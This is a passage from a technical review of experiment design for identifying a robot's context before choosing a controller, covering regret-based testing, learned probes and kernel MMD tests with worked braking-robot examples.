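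After the test, a separate procedure removes every model that could not have produced the recording. Harirchi, Yong and Ozay (2017), in *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models*, use the same kind of elimination without choosing the input. It works if the models are T-distinguishable under every allowed input, meaning that no two of them can produce the same recording over T time steps. If two models aren't, Harirchi and colleagues calculate how much the noise in them would have to differ to make their recordings identical. When this difference stops growing as the recording gets longer, recording for more time is unlikely to help. They suggest better sensors or less noise. An operator who can choose the input could also design one to tell the models apart.

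### A guarantee with a chosen error level

Hard bounds on the noise are often unrealistic. Cheong and Manchester (2013), in *Input Design for Model Discrimination and Fault Detection via Convex Relaxation*, instead assume normally distributed noise with a known maximum variance. For each model, they work out the noise and starting state needed to produce the recording, and they reject the model if that noise is implausibly large.

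A good input produces data that the wrong models can explain only by assuming a lot of noise. Cheong and Manchester derive a threshold for each pair of models and prove that if the input pushes every pair past its threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ only the true model remains, where δ is the accepted error level. One could also choose the input with the largest KL divergence, but the designer would not know from that alone how reliable the answer is.

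With normally distributed noise, the floor robot would still confuse dry and wet ground 16% of the time using a pulse of size 5, the threshold for certainty when errors are bounded. A single pulse would have to be about 8.2 to reduce this to 5%. Repeating a weaker pulse also becomes an option, because random errors average out.

The designer can use the thresholds to find either the weakest input that passes them all or the most discriminating input within a limit on its size or on the machine's response. Both problems are hard to solve exactly in general. Cheong and Manchester first remove one condition and solve the easier problem that results, then search at random near its solution for an input that works for the original problem. With only two models and a limit on total power, solving the easier problem is enough to find the best input.

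One study simulated the mechanism that sets the angle of a wind turbine's blades. A drop in hydraulic pressure makes this mechanism respond more slowly and overshoot more. In 1,000 simulations of each condition, a test using a specially designed one-second input identified the correct condition with high probability. With a simple step input, a common choice in practice, the test could not distinguish the conditions. After a step, the blades eventually reach the same angle in either condition, so only their movement towards that angle differs.

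### Probes learned by practice

The designs described so far need a model of each context, or at least a learned model of the whole family of contexts. Around 2019, reinforcement learning researchers tried to learn the probe by training one policy to explore for a few steps and another to do the task with the information gained.

Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, rewarded the exploring policy for making the environment easier to predict. One network predicted the next state from the current state and action. A second network made the same prediction but also received a summary of a ten-step probe. The reward increased with the amount by which the summary reduced the prediction error. They tested this on a simulated one-legged hopper with eight hidden properties, such as masses and friction, and on a robot arm that strikes an object of unknown mass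 and damping.

| Policy | Hopper reward (higher is better) | Striker distance from goal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No probe, trained on many environments | 1025 | 0.297 m |
| Random probe | 1101 | 0.410 m |
| Learned probe | 1303 | 0.162 m |
| Given the true properties | 1474 | 0.133 m |

The random probe did worse than no probe on the striking task, so extra data don't always help. Rewarding the probe for success in the later task also worked badly, probably because that success often has little to do with the probe. But the main results depend on returning the machine to its starting position after the probe, and a real machine often has to begin the task from wherever the probe leaves it. Without this reset, the hopper's reward fell to 1193, and the striking arm did no better than with no probe.

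In *Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zha and colleagues (2019) allowed only one attempt at each new system, without a reset. A probe lasting a few steps, around 5% of the episode, produced a short trajectory. One network compressed this trajectory into a few numbers, which a single controller used for the rest of the episode. They rewarded the probe according to how well a second network could reconstruct the trajectory from those numbers.

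This reward can favour the wrong probes. For the floor robot, the average log-likelihood of the readings is at most the negative of their entropy. Their entropy equals the noise entropy plus the expected information gain. Since the noise is the same for every pulse, the reward is highest when the pulse is zero and reveals nothing. Yang and colleagues argue that randomness prevents the policy from learning to stay still, because trajectories from different systems will differ anyway, but a parked robot's readings are the same noise on every surface.

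Still, their probe worked well in some simulations. In a navigation task where a hidden switch reversed the effect of every action, controllers trained to cope with both cases almost never succeeded, while the probing method solved the task quickly. Probing also helped in simulated HIV treatment, where patients needed different drug schedules. It made little difference in the task of swinging up a two-part pendulum whose masses and lengths varied slightly, and a controller trained for difficult cases did slightly better. A separate probe seems most valuable when the contexts call for very different actions.

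### Designing the experiment in a simulator

In *ASID*, Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) start from a simulator whose physical parameters may be wrong. They point out that learning about a system can be much easier than performing the task. Hitting a ball to a particular place with a robot arm requires knowing the ball's mass, but almost any contact with the ball will reveal it. A rough simulator may therefore be good enough to design the experiment even when it is too inaccurate to train the final controller.

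One measure of an experiment is its *Fisher information*, which describes how sensitive the probability of a recording is to a small change in a parameter. For the brake pulse, the Fisher information about the grip b is u² divided by the noise variance, or 4u². An unbiased estimate of b therefore has a variance of at least 1/(4u²). With a single pulse of size 1, its standard deviation is at least 0.5, much larger than the 0.2 difference in grip between dry and wet ground.

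In this example, the KL divergence between two surfaces is exactly half the Fisher information times the squared difference in b. In most systems this holds only approximately, and only for small differences. Fisher information is therefore a good guide to how well an experiment can distinguish nearby values of a continuous parameter, but it can be misleading for a list of contexts that are far apart.

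With several parameters, the information is a matrix, and Memmel and colleagues look for the exploration policy that minimizes the sum of the diagonal entries of its inverse. That sum is the lower limit on the total squared error. It depends on the true parameters, which are not yet known, so they average it over a range of plausible values. They train the exploration policy in the simulator, run it on the real robot, usually for a single episode, and use the recording to correct the simulator. They then train the task controller in the corrected simulator. They applied this method to moving a ball, opening a laptop, balancing a rod and playing shuffleboard.

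On a legged robot, maximizing information directly can produce erratic movements. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) keeps an existing walking controller and optimizes only the commands it receives, such as changes of speed or gait. This limits the experiments to movements the controller can already perform.

A different problem arises when two parameters have similar effects. When the floor robot brakes with u = 0.5v, its next speed is (a − 0.5b)v plus a disturbance, where a depends on drag and b on grip. The data determine only the combination a − 0.5b, so b cannot be estimated unless a is known, even though changing either one alone alters the speed. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) scores each parameter separately by the effect that remains after accounting for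 all the others. Earlier methods combine the errors of all parameters into one total, which does not show the designer which parameter is hard to identify. The new scores improved identification and the transfer of controllers in simulations of two legged robots and a small drone.

Other recent work returns to expected information gain. *ASBI* (2025) handles simulators that can generate trajectories but cannot calculate their probabilities. It trains a network to estimate the belief from simulated data, chooses the next action by an approximate information gain, and starts the next round from the updated belief. *Learning What Matters* (2026) applies information-based exploration to simulated robots with 31 to 119 physical parameters, including a humanoid and a robotic hand. Few contexts on a designer's list would require that much detail. Telling three floors apart, for example, is a much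 smaller problem than estimating a hundred parameters.

Arbelaiz, Arora and Pillow (2026), in *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems*, choose inputs that reduce uncertainty about the system's next move, averaged over a region of states and inputs that matters to the user. Their model adds up fixed nonlinear functions with unknown weights. With normally distributed noise, this makes the information gain easy to calculate. For a single predicted quantity it is

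½ ln(variance before ÷ variance after)

where the variance measures how uncertain the prediction is. Like Achterhold and Stueckler, they apply only the first planned input and then plan again.

One test system has two valleys with a ridge between them. Without a sustained push, it tends to stay in one valley and produce nearly the same data repeatedly. In 20 repetitions of a 25-second experiment, planning further ahead generally led to faster learning and fewer runs that got stuck. The planned inputs clearly outperformed white noise of equal power, in which each input is independent of the last. The best fixed input was pink noise, which changes slowly enough to push the system over the ridge occasionally. If a designer knows that a system needs long pushes, a simple signal of this kind may be worth trying before a complicated planner.

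### What the designer must know beforehand

| Method | Knowledge required | Guarantee of the right context |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | A linear model of each context and strict bounds on every disturbance | Certain, if the models and bounds are correct |
| Cheong and Manchester | A linear model of each context and a limit on the noise variance | Correct with a chosen probability, if the assumptions hold |
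| Achterhold and Stueckler | Recordings from many similar systems, grouped by system | None |
| Zhou and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Training on many similar systems, usually in a simulator | None |
| Memmel and colleagues | A simulator with the right kinds of parameters | None; limits the error of parameter estimates |
| *ASBI* | A simulator and an initial belief about its parameters | None |
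| Arbelaiz and colleagues | Exact measurements of the whole state, a known noise level and suitable model functions | None; reduces uncertainty about the dynamics |

The methods with guarantees require the most specific knowledge. Ding and colleagues' method needs a formula for a malicious driver, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that formula. The learning methods don't need such a formula, but they need many example systems, which a designer with three floors and one robot may not have outside a simulator.

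For a short list of contexts, it seems sensible to start with the separating-input problem, at least in its probabilistic form. The computation can be done before the test, and failure to find an input is informative if the method is exact. When the only models are simulators, an information-based search is easier to apply. The designer can then run the chosen probe many times in each simulated context and count how often the resulting label is wrong. This gives an error rate for every pair of contexts, including pairs that a good average might hide, but it does not measure errors in the simulator. In either case, the input has to be safe in every listed context, and a difference between two contexts is worth detecting only if it would change the choice of controller.

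## Testing only what would change the choice of controller

An experiment can identify the context perfectly and still be a waste of time, because its purpose is to help choose a controller. The case for testing less goes as follows:

1. A test has value only if at least one of its results would change the choice of controller.
2. If one controller is best in every context that is still possible, nobody needs to know which of them holds.
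3. Experiments should therefore reduce expected *regret*, not uncertainty about the context. Regret is the performance lost by using the chosen controller instead of the best one for the true context.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the floor robot is on dry ground with probability 90% and on ice with probability 10%. It has a fast controller, which does well on dry ground but crashes on ice, and a slow one that is acceptable on both. The example and its payoffs are invented.

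| Choice | Payoff on dry ground | Payoff on ice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast controller | 10 | −40 | 5.0 |
| Slow controller | 6 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Perfect test, then the better controller | 10 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Test that is wrong 5% of the time, then the controller it favours | 9.8 | 1.8 | 9.0 |

Without a test, the slow controller is the better choice, with an expected payoff of 5.8. A perfect test raises the expected payoff to 9.4, so it is worth 3.6, and no other test can be worth more. A test that is wrong 5% of the time in each context is worth 3.2.

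*The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) traces this way of valuing information to Howard (1966) and to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). The value of perfect information also equals the expected regret of the best choice without a test. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses this identity to explain when people ask a question before acting. The slow controller has a regret of 4 on dry ground and none on ice, so its expected regret is 3.6.

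If the test is wrong with probability e in each context, following its result gives an expected payoff of 9.4 − 8e, compared with 5.8 for using the slow controller without testing. A single brake pulse of size 1, which confuses dry ground and ice 24% of the time, is therefore worth about 1.7. The value falls to zero at an error rate of 45%, although the test still provides some information. At 46%, for example, a "dry" result lowers the probability of ice from 10% to 8.6%. But the fast controller is the better choice only below 8.3%, so the robot should use the slow one whatever the result.

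*Revelation Control* (Wang, 2026) proves the first step in general, showing that extra information has zero value exactly when some rule that ignores it is still optimal. The paper applies this to training language models, where a probe is a short stretch of further training. If the model keeps what it learned during the probe, part of the work spent on the probe also advances the training. A robot might similarly save time by testing its brakes on the way to its first job.

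The benefit of a test must still outweigh the time, wear and risk it involves. *Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization in some adaptive control* (2022) makes this trade-off for controllers that learn while running by summing the performance lost because of the test signal and the performance lost because of remaining uncertainty. In the braking example, even a perfect test is not worth running if the combined loss from time, wear and risk exceeds 3.6.

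### Contexts that share a controller

The ground may also be wet, in which case the fast controller earns 9 and the slow one 6. The fast controller is best on both dry and wet ground, so a robot that has ruled out ice can stop testing. This saves a lot of testing, because dry and wet are the hardest pair to tell apart.

With the warehouse beliefs (70% dry, 28% wet, 2% ice), only 0.10 of the 0.68 nats of uncertainty concern whether the floor is icy. Suppose the robot can run one of two tests, each of which detects a single surface with certainty but cannot distinguish the other two:

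| Test | Expected information gain | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Detects wet ground | 0.59 nats | 0 |
| Detects ice | 0.10 nats | 0.88 |

A designer who maximizes information gain picks the first test, but the robot then uses the fast controller whatever the result. The second test prevents a crash in 2% of cases, and each prevented crash is worth 44.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives a more extreme case. There are 100 equally likely hypotheses, 99 of which call for the same decision, and 100 tests that each detect a different hypothesis. Testing for the remaining hypothesis settles the decision immediately. A rule that tries to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible scores all the tests equally, so it may need about 50 of them on average.

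Sometimes several decisions work for the same hypothesis. The method in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) stops testing once a single decision would succeed under every remaining hypothesis. For example, a robot hand pressing a button doesn't need to know the button's exact position if one push would work for every position still possible. This rule suits tasks that either succeed or fail. Under it, the braking robot would never test, because the slow controller is acceptable everywhere, and it would give up the extra payoff of the fast one.

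Merging contexts that share a best controller into one class can hide a distinction that affects the choice while other contexts remain possible. If the robot knew that the floor was either dry or icy, it should use the fast controller when the probability of ice is below 8.3%. If the floor was either wet or icy, the limit would be 6.4%, because the fast controller gains less on wet ground. When the probability of ice is 7%, learning whether the other possible surface is dry or wet would therefore change the choice, even though the fast controller is best on both. A calculation of expected regret accounts for this difference.

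### Regret is also a kind of uncertainty

The third step slightly overstates the contrast between regret and uncertainty. *Action-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) proves that the lowest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve is a measure of uncertainty, and that every standard measure of uncertainty corresponds to at least one decision problem. Entropy is the lowest expected loss for a forecaster who reports probabilities and receives a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the truth. Choosing experiments by information gain therefore optimizes for that forecaster's problem, which may have little to do with braking.

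With p as the probability of ice and only dry ground and ice on the list, the lowest expected regret is

the smaller of 44p (fast controller) and 4(1 − p) (slow controller).

A perfect test is worth the most, 3.67, at p = 1/12. At p = 1/2, where entropy peaks, it is worth only 2 because the slow controller is already a fairly safe choice.

All of this assumes that the designer picks the best controller given their beliefs after the test. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows that under a fixed decision rule, better information can make the expected result worse. One such rule would be to deploy the controller for the most likely context, which seems like the obvious way to use an identification experiment.

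Suppose the probability of ice is 60%. Without a test, the rule deploys the slow controller, for an expected payoff of 4.8. If the robot runs a test that is wrong 30% of the time, a "dry" result still leaves a 39% probability of ice, but the rule deploys the fast controller because dry is more likely. The expected payoff falls to −2.0. A designer who compared expected payoffs would have ignored that result and lost only the payoff given up to run the test. An identification procedure that outputs only a label discards the probabilities needed for this comparison.

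### One robust controller instead

The slow controller is a simple *robust controller*, a single rule meant to be acceptable in every context. Testing is attractive in the example because the slow controller earns 4 less than the best controller on dry ground. If an engineer improved it to earn 9.8 on dry ground and still 4 on ice, even a perfect test would add only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A few seconds of test braking could easily lose more than that.

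Boluki, Qian and Dougherty (2018), in *Experimental Design via Generalized Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty*, measure how much worse, on average, the best single solution for all possible systems performs than the best solution for each system. They then choose the experiment they expect to shrink this difference most.

In control engineering, *Issues, Progress and New Results in Robust Adaptive Control* (Fekri, Athans and Pascoal, 2006) recommends a similar comparison before building an adaptive controller. The designer first finds the best single controller for the whole range of an unknown parameter, which gives a lower bound on performance, and then the best controller for each of many closely spaced values, as if the value were known, which gives an upper bound. If the bounds are close, adaptation can improve performance only a little. Adding sensors or actuators can sometimes make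 the single controller good enough.

The same two bounds can define the contexts. Fekri and colleagues start at one end of the parameter's range and widen an interval for as long as one controller achieves at least, say, 75% of the best possible performance at every value inside it, then begin the next interval. This method groups conditions by how well one controller performs in them, whereas Baumann and Schön's margin η compares responses to a test. But the method requires a mathematical model with known error bounds, which a designer who relies on learned controllers may not have.

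Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, measured the trade-off for learned controllers on a simulated pendulum. A second simulation with hidden mass and length stood in for the real machine. They could either estimate the two values from test runs with random motor torques or train one controller on a range of values. Scores are negative, and higher is better:

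| Preparation | Average score |
|---|---|
| No test runs, trained at the assumed values | −771 |
| No test runs, trained over the whole plausible range | −749 |
| 5 test runs, trained at the estimated values | about −420 |
| 10 test runs, trained at the estimated values | −344 |
| 50 test runs, trained at the estimated values | −337 |

The controller trained on the whole range did poorly even though the range included the true values. But when the assumed values were already close to the true ones, test runs improved the score by only 29, compared with 434 in the main experiment. The setup also favoured measurement, because the training simulator could match the hidden one exactly. Rizvi and Tomar expect robust training to be more useful when unmodelled friction or delays make an exact match impossible.

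The two approaches can also be combined. For tasks that require precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics first, then training the controller on variations that cover the remaining uncertainty. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), training on a wide range of variations makes a controller cautious, which is useful when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

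### Choosing a genetic circuit

*Experimental Design for Controller Selection in Synthetic Biology* (Palanques-Tost, Weiss and Belta, 2026) compares regret-based testing with uncertainty reduction. The controllers are genetic circuits, which sense molecules in a cell and produce other molecules in response. Biologists can build only a limited set of circuits, so the designer chooses from a finite library. The candidate set is a finite list of models of the cell, called *plant hypotheses*, and several of them may share the same best circuit.

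In each simulated case, the circuit had to keep a marker of damage low without producing too much of a therapeutic molecule. An experiment consisted of adding the damage marker from outside and measuring it at three times, with noise. Each round of the procedure has four steps:

1. Update the belief over the models by Bayes' rule.
2. Calculate each circuit's regret under every model, average it using the belief, and select the circuit with the lowest average.
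3. Stop if this average is 0.05 or less.
4. Otherwise, simulate possible results of each available experiment, and run the one with the largest expected fall in the lowest average regret.

The cases differed in what the designer did not know. In the first, the treatment became harmful when damage was very high, so only strong disturbances were informative. In the second, an unobserved molecule determined whether the treatment helped or harmed. In the third, the cell gradually developed tolerance. Palanques-Tost and colleagues ran each case with 50 random seeds and counted a run as successful if it ended with the correct circuit and a regret below 0.05.

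| Case | Regret rule: rounds (successes) | Uncertainty rule: rounds (successes) | Random choice: rounds (successes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at high damage | 3.14 (50) | 3.65 (49) | 5.62 (48) |
| Hidden molecule | 2.86 (49) | 4.24 (49) | 5.66 (47) |
| Tolerance | 3.59 (49) | 4.50 (50) | 5.81 (48) |

The regret rule was significantly faster in all three cases, with similar success. It saved about 0.5 to 1.5 rounds compared with the uncertainty rule, which could matter for a laboratory experiment but hardly for a one-second brake test. However, all three methods stopped at the same regret threshold. A designer who kept testing until only one model remained would probably have needed more rounds.

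Testing is guaranteed to stop if, for every belief whose lowest expected regret is still above the threshold, some experiment is expected to reduce that regret by at least a fixed amount d, where d is above zero. The average number of rounds is then at most the initial regret divided by d. For example, if the initial regret is 3.6 and d is 0.5, testing takes at most 7.2 rounds on average. If no such d exists, this guarantee does not hold. The result also assumes that experiments are repeatable and that the calculations are exact.

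### Unknown tasks and misjudged payoffs

A payoff table covers only one task and one set of controllers. If the warehouse robot later has to carry glass, a fast stop on wet ground may no longer be acceptable, and the skipped test to tell dry ground from wet would then matter. More general knowledge is easier to reuse. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* estimated the physical parameters of a four-legged robot with a 4.7 kg load, then used the estimates to train controllers for jumping forward, jumping while turning, and following commanded speeds and body angles.

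A designer can sometimes get both general and task-specific information from one experiment. In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) designed experiments for locating a source, managing an epidemic and setting drug doses. A much wider range of experiments was close to optimal when judged by the quality of the later decision than when judged by information gain alone. The designer may be able to pick an experiment from that range that also helps with other tasks.

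Estimated payoffs can be wrong too, especially for rare accidents. With the test that is wrong 5% of the time, the fast controller ends up on ice in only 0.5% of runs. But if the true payoff of a crash is −1,000 rather than −40, following the test earns 4.2 on average, less than the 5.8 from using the slow controller without any test. Wang proves more generally that limiting how often decisions go wrong cannot guarantee a benefit unless the severity of the errors is also limited. If nobody can credibly estimate the payoff of a crash, it is safer to make avoiding crashes a constraint that the controller must satisfy than to assign a crash a negative payoff.

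The calculations also assume that the true system is on the list. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) relaxes this assumption by scoring an experiment on its worst case over models near the assumed one.

### Tests that are useful only together

Looking only one experiment ahead can miss useful combinations. When the probability of ice is 10%, one run of the test with a 46% error rate is worth nothing. Two independent runs are worth about 0.12, because two "dry" results lower the probability of ice to 7.5%, below the limit for the fast controller. A rule that values one test at a time scores the first run at zero, so d is also zero.

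The value of a test can also depend on which other tests are run. Suppose the robot has a perfect grip sensor, but there is a 50% chance that a technician connected it backwards. Neither checking the wiring nor reading the sensor gives any information about the floor on its own, but together they identify the surface and are worth 3.6.

Golovin and colleagues built a larger version of this puzzle, in which one preliminary test makes a set of later tests informative. With 1,024 possible answers, 11 well-chosen tests are enough. A rule that always picks the test with the largest immediate reduction in regret, or in uncertainty about the answer, skips the preliminary test and checks the answers one at a time.

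Their remedy draws a link between every two hypotheses that call for different decisions and weights it by the product of the two probabilities. A test cuts a link when it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses, and the algorithm runs the test that is expected to cut the most weight. In the wiring example there are four hypotheses, one for each combination of surface and wiring, and four links between dry and ice. Checking the wiring cuts three of them, so the algorithm counts its value in preparing for the next test. Golovin and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. The proof treats every noisy outcome as a separate hypothesis, which can make the list of hypotheses very long. With three floors and a handful of tests, it may be simpler to calculate the value of every pair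 of tests.

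## Matching a new trajectory to recorded ones

Calculating how useful a test would be requires a model that predicts its results. A designer may have only labelled recordings, say one run each on dry ground, wet ground and ice, with no probability distribution for any of them. Without a likelihood, the designer can't apply Bayes' rule, but can still find the stored recording most similar to the new one and decide how close the two must be to count as a match. Baumann and Schön make this comparison using MMD, the distance they also use to define contexts.

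### Maximum mean discrepancy

If two distributions p and q differ, some function f has a different average under each. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD as the largest such difference:

MMD(p, q) = largest value of (average of f under p − average of f under q)

Here f can be any function in a fixed class of smooth functions. If the class is too small, it may contain no function that reveals the difference, but if it is too large, some function in it will separate almost any two finite samples, even samples from the same source.

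Gretton and colleagues build the class from a *kernel* k(a, b), which measures how similar two readings are. A Gaussian kernel equals 1 when the readings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Nobody then has to search through the functions, because the squared MMD depends only on average similarities. For two recordings X and Y with r readings each, the sample formula is

MMD²(X, Y) = (1/r²) Σ k(xi, xj) + (1/r²) Σ k(yi, yj) − (2/r²) Σ k(xi, yj)

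where each sum runs over all i and j. The first two terms are the average similarity within each recording, and the last is twice the average similarity between them.

Suppose the floor robot has stored two readings from brake pulses of size 2 on dry ground, 1.5 and 2.5, and two on ice, 0.0 and 1.0. On an unknown floor, the same pulse gives 0.5 and 1.0. With the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²), readings that differ by 0.5 have a similarity of 0.78, those that differ by 1 have 0.37, and those that differ by 2 have only 0.02. The averages are:

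| Stored recording | Within the new recording | Within the stored recording | Between the two | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.889 | 0.684 | 0.318 | 0.94 |
| Ice | 0.889 | 0.684 | 0.731 | 0.11 |

The new recording is much closer to ice. The distance to ice is above zero, but even two recordings from the same floor would rarely match exactly. The formula is also biased upward because it includes each reading's comparison with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. Leaving those comparisons out removes the bias, but the estimate can then be negative, as it would be for ice (−0.32).

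With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it can detect more than a change in the mean. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a normal distribution and a more sharply peaked one that has the same mean and variance. A degree-two polynomial kernel cannot distinguish such a pair.

The kernel's *length scale* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a poor choice can leave the MMD unable to distinguish the stored recordings. If the length scale is very large, all readings look alike and every MMD is close to zero. If it is very small, each reading resembles only itself, and the squared MMD is 2/r for every stored recording. Baumann and Schön calculate the length scale from the data, as Gretton and colleagues suggest.

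### Spacing out the samples

The statistical guarantees for MMD assume that the readings in a recording are independent. Readings from separate brake pulses may be, but successive points on a trajectory are not, because each state depends on the previous one. So a thousand readings taken within a tenth of a second may contain little more information than a single reading.

For example, if the floor robot under a gentle controller keeps half its speed at each step, plus a random disturbance, the correlation between speeds five steps apart is 3%. If it keeps 99%, the correlation takes about 300 steps to fall to 5%.

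Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems*, deal with this by keeping only widely spaced samples. They estimate the necessary spacing a* from data:

1. Record several independent trajectories.
2. Take two states from each, separated by a time steps.
3. Measure how strongly the earlier states depend on the later ones across the trajectories. The measure is itself an MMD, between the joint distribution of the two states and the distribution they would have if they were independent.
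4. Increase a until a statistical test no longer detects any dependence.

The designer then keeps only every a*-th sample. The procedure can also reveal systems whose samples remain dependent however far apart they are. For a point that moved around a circle in equal steps, the measured dependence stayed constant as the gap between samples grew.

The test can become useless when samples are too close together in time. Solowjow and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories from the same chaotic system, the Lorenz equations, using a test meant to report a false difference at most 5% of the time. With samples 20 time units apart, the test reported a false difference in 2.67% of cases. When they took 100 samples within 10 time units, the rate rose to 51%. Each short stretch covered only part of the system's range, so two stretches of the same system often looked different.

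### Recognising a restricted knee

Solowjow and colleagues also tried the method on people. They recorded 35 healthy volunteers walking on a treadmill, once normally and once with a brace that kept the left knee straight. A sensor on the left shoe measured rotation in three directions. The dependence between samples mostly disappeared after about five footsteps. A spacing of around 600 samples, or six seconds, would have fitted the theory better, but they used 400 to avoid losing too much data, which left 25 points per trajectory.

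To classify a walk, they hid its label, calculated its MMD to each of the other 69 walks and copied the label of the closest one. They compared this with two standard classifiers that used 19 hand-chosen features, such as the largest values and main frequencies:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Closest recording by MMD | 95.7% |
| Logistic regression | 92.5% |
| Support vector machine | 86.9% |

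The comparison slightly favours MMD, which could use all the other walks, while each standard classifier learned from two-thirds of them. Still, MMD achieved good accuracy with only 25 points and no hand-chosen features. It recognised 99.99% of the normal walks but must have recognised only about 91% of those with the brace. If the brace stood for a dangerous context, the method would miss it about one time in eleven.

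### Why detection needs a minimum gap

Copying the label of the closest recording always gives an answer, even if no stored recording is a good match. Baumann and Schön instead accept a context only if its squared MMD is below a threshold. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Store a recording for each known context, thinned to a spacing of a*.
2. Run the safe starting controller with an added test signal in the unknown context, and thin the new recording in the same way.
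3. Calculate the squared MMD between the new recording and each stored one in turn.
4. Return the first context below the threshold, or report an unlisted context if there is none.

A two-sample test can limit the chance of rejecting the right context without any assumptions about the distributions, but limiting the chance of accepting a wrong context requires some.

Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction that works against any test. They draw a pool of readings from a continuous distribution p and define q as the distribution that picks a reading from this pool at random. The distributions differ because q can produce only the values in the pool. But a sample from q looks exactly like a sample from p unless a value repeats. For 50 readings from a pool of 2,500, there is a 61% chance that no value repeats. With a pool of a million, the chance is 99.9%.

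Assuming a minimum gap η between contexts rules out such cases. Baumann and Schön set the gap and the threshold together:

η = 4 √(2K/r) × (1 + √(2 ln(2/δMMD)))

threshold = 2 √(2K/r) × (1 + √(2 ln(2/δ′MMD)))

K is the kernel's largest value, r is the number of samples left after thinning, and δMMD is the accepted probability of naming the wrong context. The second error level, δ′MMD, comes from δMMD = (δ′MMD + 2ε)/3, where ε is the probability that two thinned recordings of the same context look too different.

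The gap is a little more than twice the threshold. The true distance is zero between two recordings of the same context and more than η between recordings of two different contexts. In either case, sampling errors should rarely move the estimate across the threshold.

### The pendulum experiment

On the Furuta pendulum, Baumann and Schön added a *chirp*, a signal whose frequency rises over time, to the safe starting controller's commands. Each recording had 2,500 samples, which would take 12.5 seconds at the 200 Hz they state for their simulated version. They kept every 50th sample and compared the result with the recordings for no weight, weight 1 and weight 2. The method identified the right context every time they needed it. In the simulation, where they changed the pole's mass and length, they ran an identification experiment before each of 1,000 trials, again without an error.

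The guarantee is much weaker than these results. Baumann and Schön calculated that 2,500 samples are enough to guarantee distinguishing weight 2 from either of the other contexts, but that they would have needed around 350,000 to guarantee distinguishing weight 1 from no weight.

Even this calculation is too generous, because it uses the number of samples before thinning, whereas r in the formula is the number left afterwards. Keeping every 50th of 2,500 samples leaves 50, which raises η from 0.42 to 2.97 when K = 1 and δMMD = 0.05. The squared MMD cannot exceed 2 with such a kernel, since each of the two within-recording averages is at most 1 and the between-recording average cannot be negative. With η at 2.97, therefore, no two conditions could be far enough apart to count as different contexts. η falls below 2 only with at least 111 thinned samples, and collecting 350,000 samples at four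 per second would take about 24 hours.

The threshold is just as loose, at least 1.31 for 50 samples. If the floor robot recorded 50 pulses of size 2 on each surface, with the kernel from the earlier example, the squared MMD between dry ground and ice would be about 0.9. The rule would therefore accept the dry recording on ice, and it would stop there if the dry recording came first on the list. Baumann and Schön give no numerical threshold for the pendulum runs, but this one seems unlikely to have produced their perfect results.

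Choosing the closest recording could explain the record better, because the right context then only has to be closer than the others, however large the distances are. In the example with two readings per recording, the threshold would be at least 6.6 and would reject nothing, but the ice recording is clearly the closest.

The observed accuracy and the guarantee also cover different situations. The 1,000 simulated runs produced no errors, so the true error rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for the contexts, controller and chirp tested. The guarantee must hold for any distributions at least η apart, including ones far harder to separate than the pendulum's.

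### MMD or its square

Part of the gap between theory and practice comes from squaring. The corresponding limit in Gretton and colleagues' work applies to MMD itself. If the two distributions are the same, the estimated MMD stays below

√(2K/r) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α)))

with probability at least 1 − α. Baumann and Schön use an expression of the same form, doubled and with a slightly different error level, as a limit on the squared MMD. The difference is large because squaring makes small numbers much smaller. For 2,500 samples and α = 0.05, Gretton and colleagues' limit is 0.098, or 0.0095 when squared, compared with a threshold of at least 0.19 in Baumann and Schön's rule.

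Another result by Gretton and colleagues limits how far the estimate can be from the true MMD when the distributions differ. With K = 1 and error levels of 5%, the two results together guarantee detection if the true MMD is above 12.7/√r, and so if its square is above about 162/r. The smallest squared MMD that each approach is guaranteed to detect is:

| Samples after thinning | Baumann and Schön | Derived from Gretton and colleagues |
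|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.97 (impossible) | 3.23 (impossible) |
| 2,500 | 0.42 | 0.065 |
| 350,000 | 0.036 | 0.0005 |

If K and δMMD have these values, the figure of 350,000 samples implies a squared MMD of about 0.036 between no weight and weight 1. By the second calculation, roughly 4,600 independent samples would be enough. At four per second, collecting them would take 19 minutes instead of 24 hours. Even with the square corrected, the 50 samples used in the actual experiment are too few for the guarantee to apply.

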